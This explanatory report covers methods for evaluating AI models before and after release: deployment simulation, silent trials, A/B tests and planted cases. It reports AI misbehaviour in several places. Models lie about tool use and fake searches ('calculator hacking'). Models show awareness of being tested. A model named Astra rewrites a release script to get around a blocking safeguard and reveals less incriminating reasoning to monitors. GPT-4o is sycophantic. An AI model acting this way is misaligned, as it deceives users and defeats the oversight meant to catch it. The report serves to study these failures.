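Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Nine categories and three upgrades give 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). But three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the test predicted no change because no model gave an unsafe answer. In the ten comparisons where both methods predicted a change, deployment simulation was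 right in nine and the difficult prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Deployment simulation did better each time, but by less than the 92% and 54% suggest.

The forecasts were often about the right size as well. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4, given as flags per 100,000 replies, show how much the error varied.

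| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold increase in lying about tools almost exactly. For fabricated facts, the old rate would have been a much better predictor than the simulation. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that this would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

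Over all 20 categories, deployment simulation did no better than assuming no change. The planned test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If the grader flagged *K* of *N* replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*))/*N*

and lower is better. The formula heavily punishes a forecast close to zero for something that then happens. Deployment simulation had the better score in 11 categories and the worse one in nine, and its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three. The losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking more than cancelled the gain on lying about tools.

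Williams and colleagues point out that the method did best in categories whose rates changed most. Its forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, however, and OpenAI concedes that even occasional large errors make it hard for a developer to trust a forecast of a large increase.

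The timing also weakens the result. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made its method look better than it was. In the comparison with difficult prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The paper no longer counts the corrected result as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not clearly beat either of the simpler methods.

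The audit in step 3 has had one real chance to find something new. When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact, the audit found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

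### Errors from the simulation and errors from the traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people send the new model different requests. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed it on its own conversations.

- To measure the error from the environment, they compared this replay with GPT-5.4's real rates. The model and the traffic were the same, so any gap came from the simulation.
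- To measure the error from changed traffic, they compared it with GPT-5.4 replayed on conversations from GPT-5.2. This time the model and the simulation were the same.

The environment caused the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the errors arose because they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but confirming this will take another round of forecasts and checks. The two errors can also partly cancel each other, so one accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation is accurate.

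In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during the same period, which makes the finding less clear. Still, it suggests sampling traffic from the most recent weeks rather than from a much longer period, as the team did.

The insurer can check its replay before it has a new version by running the current assistant on claims that assistant has already handled. If the replay sends 6% of claims to investigation but the assistant originally sent 3%, the replay is faulty, perhaps because photographs are missing or the prompt is out of date. A forecast for the new version made with this replay would have the same fault.

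### Whether the model can tell

A model is also less likely to suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, when the test uses real conversations. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work, each in a fresh session, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic and 5.12% of those from simulated traffic.

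The traditional tests were recognizable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones and between 0.84% and 76% of runs in traditional tests, depending on the test. The model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming.

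Such a close match is not surprising, because nearly everything the candidate reads in a simulated chat really came from a user or an earlier model. The measurements of reasoning also cover only the reasoning a model writes down.

### Agents that use tools

Simulation is much harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Developers can rarely restore all of them to their earlier state. If they instead gave an unreleased model access to the live systems, it could leak data or delete files during the test.

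OpenAI has a second model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call gets an identical answer, including any failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
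- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 powered both the simulator and the judge, and a more capable judge might still have noticed a difference.

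OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the newest use of the method. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user wanted an emergency change released straight from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra rewrote the release script to allow an exception and tried to go ahead. Milder flags fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

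The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge picked the simulated run as the real one in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's result than on these rates, because the original sessions came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

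That check is sensible, but both it and the monitor's verdicts depend on what the models wrote. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra may therefore have been flagged less often partly because its misbehaviour was harder to see, although it also did better in tests of its actions.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

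Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's conversations because OpenAI does not share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent OpenAI models. In the version of the analysis they report, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though nobody could have seen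 that behaviour in 2023.

Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions surprisingly accurate, which is fair given the age of the conversations, but the errors are still large. Covering 95% of the predictions means allowing for an error of a factor of 11 in either direction, so a predicted rate of 10 in 100,000 could mean anywhere from about 1 to 110. An evaluator could use the predictions to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to enforce a limit on failure rates. For the six categories most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, so they are poorly suited to testing an agent that works for hours.

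Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the forecasts for concealed uncertainty became much worse.

An evaluator can also run the same public conversations through any company's models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 prompts from such conversations through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models in almost the same order. The close match is surprising because the everyday conversations are so different from Petri's scenarios. Ordinary misbehaviour may predict dangerous misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect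 ordinary misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is correct.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals also run AI in shadow, usually under the name "silent trial". *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) treats this as another term for a shadow trial. The model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them do not see the predictions.

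*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial that uncovered a complete failure. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that may clear up by itself or may need surgery. A reliable prediction could spare some infants painful tests and get others to surgery sooner. On a random fifth of the original images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90.

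The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians examined and treated the infants as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit, recorded its predictions and later noted which patients the clinicians sent for surgery. On 523 kidney observations from 150 patients, the model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

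The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was the image format, because the model had been trained on JPEG files but received PNG files in the trial. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before the model read them, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

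Because Kwong and colleagues had found this fix by trying changes on the first trial's patients, they needed new patients to confirm it. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, with 711 observations from 202 patients. This time the AUROC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. But only about one flag in five was correct, because most of the kidneys were not obstructed.

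Replaying the original collection would not have exposed the fault, because those images were all JPEGs. The test on a random fifth of them was effectively a replay, and it gave the reassuring 0.90.

Silent trials can also show that the patients have changed. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that predicts from chest X-rays who will get worse within 96 hours. Its developers ran a preliminary version silently in a hospital from 22 May to 24 June 2020. Of the 375 examinations, 10.1% preceded a deterioration, compared with 20.3% in the stored test set. A drop like this makes an alert less useful even if the model is as good as before. An alert that catches 80% of deteriorating patients and wrongly flags 20% of the others would be right about half the time at the 20.3% rate, but less than a third of the time at 10.1%.

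Hospitals also use the results to prepare for deployment. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports on software that ran in shadow mode in the UK's National Health Service. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe to use.

Many silent trials are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 that qualified among 891 articles from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

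A silent trial also cannot show whether patients would have done better if their doctors had seen the predictions. *AI as an intervention* suggests using the silent phase to measure something closely related to the patient's eventual outcome. It suggests causal analysis of past data and randomised trials for estimating the effect on the outcome itself.

### Automated driving

Driving software can run in shadow while a person or an approved version drives. It receives data from the car's cameras and other sensors, but its steering and braking commands go only to a log. The National Academies committee describes self-driving systems that save data when the AI and the driver disagree. Those systems rely on this kind of comparison between the software's commands and the driver's actions.

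In traffic, the software's decisions can be compared with the driver's only up to the first point where they differ. If the software would have braked for a cyclist two seconds before the driver did, the log contains that decision, but the cameras keep filming from a car that has not braked. The software's next command then responds to a situation it would have avoided. Engineers can therefore judge single decisions in shadow mode, but to see how a whole manoeuvre would have ended, they have to continue it in a computer simulation, with invented reactions from the cyclist and the car behind. The claims assistant is easier to test this way because it sorts each claim only once.

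### What each method costs and reveals

For the insurer, the two methods differ mainly in the age of the cases and in what it has to build.

| | Replay | Shadow running |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Stored claims, possibly months old | This week's claims, including any new form |
| Time needed | Hours or days, even for a large sample | As long as the claims take to arrive |
| Main expense | Restoring documents, notes and tool answers | Running two versions on the live system |
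| Later outcomes | Often known already | Known weeks or months afterwards |
| Unusual cases | Developers can select them from years of records | Only those that happen to arrive |
| Faults in the live data feed | Mostly hidden | Visible |
| Risk of having trained on the test cases | Real, unless developers keep some records apart | Very small |

OpenAI describes building the infrastructure for deployment simulation as a one-time effort. After that, each new model can be tested with the same graders on a fresh sample of conversations, and covering more cases takes more computing rather than more people writing tests. The initial work can be substantial. For the coding agents, OpenAI had to recover the state of the code for every session it used.

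Shadow running needs less reconstruction but more permission. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes the requirements for a hospital in the United States. The ethics board usually gives a silent study an expedited review, but it must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device. The board requires checks for bias across patient groups, and before the software can influence care, the researchers must document how it handles deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. The live system also has to carry the extra load without slowing down, and somebody has to make sure that the silent version cannot act. If the insurer forgets to block one tool, the new assistant could pay claims that the current one has already paid.

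Because replay is quick, the insurer can use it on every candidate version and reject most of the bad ones within a day. It can then run the best candidate in shadow for a few weeks, mainly to look for problems that the stored claims could not contain. The length of the shadow run depends on which problems the insurer wants to catch. A wrong file format would show up on the first morning, while a missed fraud might take three months to surface.

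## Experiments and planted test cases in live service

The insurer can only learn how handlers and customers respond to a new version of the claims assistant by letting it handle real claims, and its mistakes will harm some customers.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the insurer gives the new version a small share of the claims and increases the share as evidence accumulates. It writes down in advance the conditions for each increase and for returning to the old version. Suppose the new version has an unnoticed fault that causes a serious error on 0.5% of claims. If graders check every claim it handles, a four-stage plan works out as follows.

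| Share of claims | Claims a week | Expected serious errors a week | Chance of seeing at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 25% | 5,000 | 25 | Almost certain |
| 100% | 20,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

The insurer would probably find this fault after it had harmed one to six families, instead of a hundred. A rarer fault can pass through the early stages unnoticed. If the rate were 0.05%, there would be a nine-in-ten chance that the first week would show no serious errors, yet the new version would make ten a week in full service.

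The length of a trial matters as well as its volume. One of the faults that degraded Claude Code in spring 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a brief trial of fresh sessions would have missed it. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, only a limited group receives the change for a set time, even if nothing seems wrong.

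Developers can also release a model to some customers before others. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first. Such partners probably don't use a model as the public does, so a first stage without problems is weak evidence that the next will go well. The insurer would have the same problem if it first used the new version on small, simple claims, since that version would look better than the old one whatever its quality.

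### Assigning versions by lottery

If the insurer moves every claim to the new version on 1 October and the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the new version may be worse, or autumn storms may have brought harder claims. In a randomised comparison, often called an A/B test, software assigns claims to the two versions at random during the same weeks, so both receive similar proportions of storm claims. According to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, every major technology company runs such experiments, and their number has grown as the cost of each additional experiment has approached zero.

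Assigning claims individually works only if the handling of one claim does not affect another. Suppose the new version marks twice as many claims as urgent. The urgent team's queue gets longer, which also delays claims that the old version marked as urgent. Customers of both versions are worse off, but the comparison may show no difference. The insurer can avoid this by assigning larger units, though this has drawbacks.

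| What the lottery assigns | Problem it reduces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | Differences in the mix of claims | Handlers see both versions and queues are shared |
| Customers | One person meeting two versions | Queues are still shared |
| Handlers | Habits learned from one version affecting work with the other | Handlers are few and differ in skill |
| Offices | Shared queues and advice between colleagues | Offices are very few and serve different customers |
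| Weeks | Shared queues, if there is only one office | Unfinished claims carry over, and weeks differ |

The last design is called a switchback. The insurer randomly chooses which version runs each week, and can exclude the first day or two of each week from the analysis while the old queue clears. Strictly alternating the versions would be riskier, because a fortnightly event, such as a partner's batch of claims, could always fall in weeks when the same version is running.

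### How many graded claims a comparison needs

Suppose the current version's ordinary error rate is 2% and the insurer hopes that the new one's is 1.5%. It wants a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it is real. It also wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

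The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The sum in square brackets, 0.0196 + 0.0148, is the variation due to chance. Dividing by the square of the 0.005 difference, which is only 0.000025, makes *n* large. The result is about 10,800 graded claims per version, or 21,600 in all. At ten minutes per claim, grading would take 3,600 hours.

The number of claims needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. The insurer needs only about 1,140 claims per version to detect an increase from 2% to 4%, so it can catch a bad release quickly. It needs about 46,000 per version to detect an improvement from 2% to 1.75%.

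These figures assume independent claims. If the lottery assigns handlers, the claims of one handler tend to have similar results, and each extra claim from that handler adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of graded claims per handler and ρ is the share of all the variation that comes from differences between handlers. Suppose 50 handlers use each version and each contributes 216 claims, which makes 10,800. If the handlers' own error rates typically differ from the average by about one percentage point, ρ is about 0.005 and the factor is about 2.1. The insurer would then need about 104 handlers for each version. Grading more claims from the same 50 would not be enough, because their information can never exceed that of 50/0.005, or 10,000, independent claims. Measuring each handler's error rate before the experiment and adjusting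 for it would recover some of the loss.

Running the other version in shadow on each claim can reduce the grading considerably because, as in a replay, graders can skip claims that both versions put in the same queue. This leaves out any effect on queue lengths. Suppose the versions disagree on 2% of claims, and on those the current version is wrong 65% of the time and the new one 40%. The overall difference is still half a percentage point, but among these claims it is 25 points. About 60 graded claims per version would be enough to detect that difference, and finding them would take about 3,000 claims per version.

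### Looking at the results too often

A manager who has to wait for 21,600 grades will want to check the results along the way. This is harmless unless the manager stops the experiment at the first "significant" result. Even if the two versions are equally good, the measured difference between them will fluctuate randomly as the grades come in, and each check adds to the chance of finding it past the significance threshold.

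| Evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Ten separate experiments would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Checking one experiment ten times produces a false alarm 19% of the time, because each check includes all the earlier claims and so its result tends to be similar to the previous one. Stopping early also exaggerates the improvement, since the manager stops when chance has made the results look best.

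Sequential tests set a stricter standard for each look so that the overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%. With ten planned looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 1.1% every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method is extremely strict at first and relaxes later, requiring about 0.3% at the fifth look and 3.7% at the tenth, so a full-length experiment loses little power. The insurer can require less evidence to withdraw a version that seems harmful than to declare an improvement.

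Another kind of sequential test allows the insurer to check the results after every claim. Suppose it wants a warning if the new version's error rate is 4% instead of 2%. It starts with a score of 1. After each error, it multiplies the score by 0.04/0.02, which is 2, because an error is twice as likely at the higher rate. After each correct decision, it multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. It stops the release if the score reaches 20. Ten errors in the first 200 claims would take the score to 20.4.

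This controls false alarms because of what happens to the score when the true rate is 2%. On average, the next claim multiplies it by

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

so it has no tendency to grow, however long the insurer watches. A score that starts at 1, cannot fall below zero and averages 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. But the test is built for one particular alternative. If the new version's rate were 2.5%, the correct decisions would usually shrink the score faster than the errors raised it, and the alarm would probably never sound.

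### Trials inside ordinary care

Hospitals have used these methods to test their own software on working staff. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes rapid randomised tests at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. The tests covered fixed reminders in the electronic health record. These reminders use no AI, but testing them involves the same difficulties. The number of such alerts had grown from 13 to 117 in five years, and clinicians ignored many of them.

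Nurses accepted one alert, a prompt to order a flu vaccine, 2% of the time. Interviews suggested that many nurses wrongly believed they needed a doctor's signature. The team wrote a new version stating that no signature was needed, and assigned about 2,000 patients to each wording. The old alert appeared 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

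After the null result, the team re-examined the software. Nurses were dismissing the alert without realising that it would return the next time they filed their notes. Removing the "dismiss" button cut the alerts to 8.4 a day, and further changes cut them to 7.3. The team did not randomise these repairs, because it no longer believed that the old alert might be as good and did not want to delay the benefit. The repairs can therefore be judged only by comparison with an earlier period. A drop of nearly two-thirds is hard to attribute to the season, though a small improvement measured this way would have been doubtful.

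The second experiment shows that randomly assigned groups of sites can differ before an experiment starts. The team randomly assigned each outpatient practice an alert that used a financial, medical or regulatory argument to encourage doctors to counsel smokers. In the first round, doctors accepted the financial message 27% of the time and the medical one 21%. But before the experiment, practices in the financial group had already accepted the ordinary alert 26% of the time, compared with 21% in the other two groups. After adjusting for differences between practices, the team found no significant effect of wording in any of the three rounds.

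NYU Langone ran experiments of this kind on ten existing practices in one year, including telephone scripts and appointment reminders, according to *Learning health systems in primary care*. But the capacity for such work is limited. *Building to learn* reports that another trial unit inside a health system received 51 applications in about 14 months, selected eight projects and had carried out five.

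### The AI assistant at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a language model in use at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship, provide most of the care there. The tool, Penda Health's AI Consult, reads their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing.

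Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. It randomized within clinics because clinics serve different populations. For the other half, the tool ran without showing them its output. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 doctors graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. During the seven-week main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

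The shadow records showed that 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red signal in the first month, so clinicians with the tool were often not seeing or not following its advice. Error rates alone would not have revealed this. Staff who watched the clinicians work found that the software was responding too slowly. Penda made it faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red signal then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% in the main period. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the model and Penda's campaign to get clinicians to use it.

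The doctors graded what clinicians wrote down, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Agreement among the doctors was only fair. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the grader, the reduction in treatment errors rose to 22%, but Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may grade notes more highly when clinicians have revised them in response to another model's feedback. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

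Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients were also poor judges of some errors. Of those who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The patients given inappropriate medicines may have been pleased to get what they expected.

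*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later, larger test of patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised by clinician because anyone who switched between having and not having the tool's advice would likely carry over what they had learned from it. The main outcome, expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the control group.

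After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the effect because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, for example, the group with the tool saw 329 patients and the control group saw 24. The insurer's calculation applies almost exactly to this trial. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would have taken 10,800 patients per group even without clustering, and the trial had fewer than 4,700. The tool may have prevented a useful number of failures, but the trial was too small to show whether it did.

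Agweyu and colleagues did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes, as the earlier study had. They offered clinicians no extra incentives to follow the advice, and in a review of 1,000 red alerts, clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases. Effects on rarer outcomes are even harder to detect. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

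### When the comparison measures the wrong thing

A large, properly randomised experiment can still favour the worse version if it measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

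Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version, and the tests on fixed questions also looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh this vague concern against the favourable results, and it decided to go ahead with the release based on those results.

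OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started a return to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The failure was harder to catch because the update had also added thumbs ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment was bound to do well on it. Adding more users to the test would not have removed this bias, and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

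A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the problem, but it would have helped only if someone was looking for it. OpenAI first explained, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The insurer could make the same mistake by asking customers to rate their satisfaction the day after they filed a claim. An assistant that marked every claim for quick payment would easily get the best ratings, and the losses from fraud would appear months later.

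The usual protection is to choose, before the experiment, a few other measures that must not get worse. Austrian and colleagues did this with safety measures for every new alert. But a fixed list covers only the harms that somebody has foreseen, and OpenAI would have had to think of sycophancy beforehand. OpenAI therefore also committed to blocking releases based on expert judgement, even when an A/B test looks good. It planned an optional early phase in which volunteers could try some models and comment on them.

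### Planted cases in airports and laboratories

Experiments compare versions of a system, but they do not supply correct answers to check its outputs against. For that, an organisation can plant test cases with known answers among the real ones.

Airports have used this method for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, so that the item appears to be inside. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine shows that the threat was artificial and restores the real image. If the screener clears the bag, the machine reports the miss. An alarm on a bag with no artificial threat leads to the normal search.

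The system measures each screener's hit rate, the share of artificial threats that the screener finds. Real weapons can't provide this figure because they are too rare and nobody learns about the ones that get through. A screener's hit rate is imprecise at first. After 50 artificial threats, a hit rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 percentage points on either side.

Artificial threats may also change how people search, because they make targets more common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. A follow-up in 2007 found that short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep searching carefully when targets became rare again.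 This supports the idea behind threat image projection, but neither experiment tested it at a checkpoint, and airport authorities publish little about how many real weapons screeners miss.

Planted threats can disrupt the work they are meant to measure. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the authorities switched off threat image projection after the attacks of September 2001, partly because they feared that screeners would mistake an artificial bomb for a real one and cause delays or panic. They began to bring it back in 2003.

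Forensic laboratories plant whole cases as blind tests, in which a sample arrives as normal evidence with a plausible case file, whereas analysts know when they are taking an ordinary proficiency test. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported in *Crisis in Drug Testing* that the US Centers for Disease Control had arranged for 13 drug-testing laboratories to receive urine samples disguised as patients'. The share of cocaine-positive samples that a laboratory missed ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests, which is the human counterpart of evaluation awareness in AI systems.

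The Houston Forensic Science Center began planting cases in 2015. Its quality staff prepare mock evidence, such as bullets, fingerprints or blood containing alcohol, and submit it through the normal channels, so the test covers storage, paperwork and reporting as well as analysis. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues reported in 2020 that analysts had recognised only about 50 of some 900 completed planted cases as tests, which shows that the disguise usually works. Because the laboratory had no comparable group working without planted cases, the results do not show whether analysts became more accurate. Blind tests are laborious, and the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that only about one in ten public crime laboratories used them in 2014.

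The insurer could plant cases to test both the assistant and the handlers. To test the assistant, it would submit disguised copies of old claims whose outcomes are known. To test the handlers, it would deliberately give some copies the wrong label and see who noticed. Random checking has turned up too few errors to measure the handlers precisely. The estimate that they catch 60% of the assistant's errors rests on only 20 errors, so its margin of error is more than 20 points either way. With 200 planted errors, the margin would be about seven points.

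But the result would apply only to the kinds of error the insurer had thought to plant. Handlers would also have less time for real customers, and the insurer would have to remove every planted claim before it triggered a payment or entered the fraud statistics.

### Known cases on live AI services

AI companies have another reason to send known cases through their live systems, because the equipment that serves the model may be faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three such faults.

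- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it worse, and two days later 16% of requests went astray in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into program code.
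- Another change released at about the same time exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and tries each change on a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. The company serves its models on three kinds of hardware, and each fault produced different symptoms on each, so users' reports contradicted one another. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

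The routing fault affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Once that happened, their later messages tended to go there too, so some users repeatedly received poor answers while others noticed nothing.

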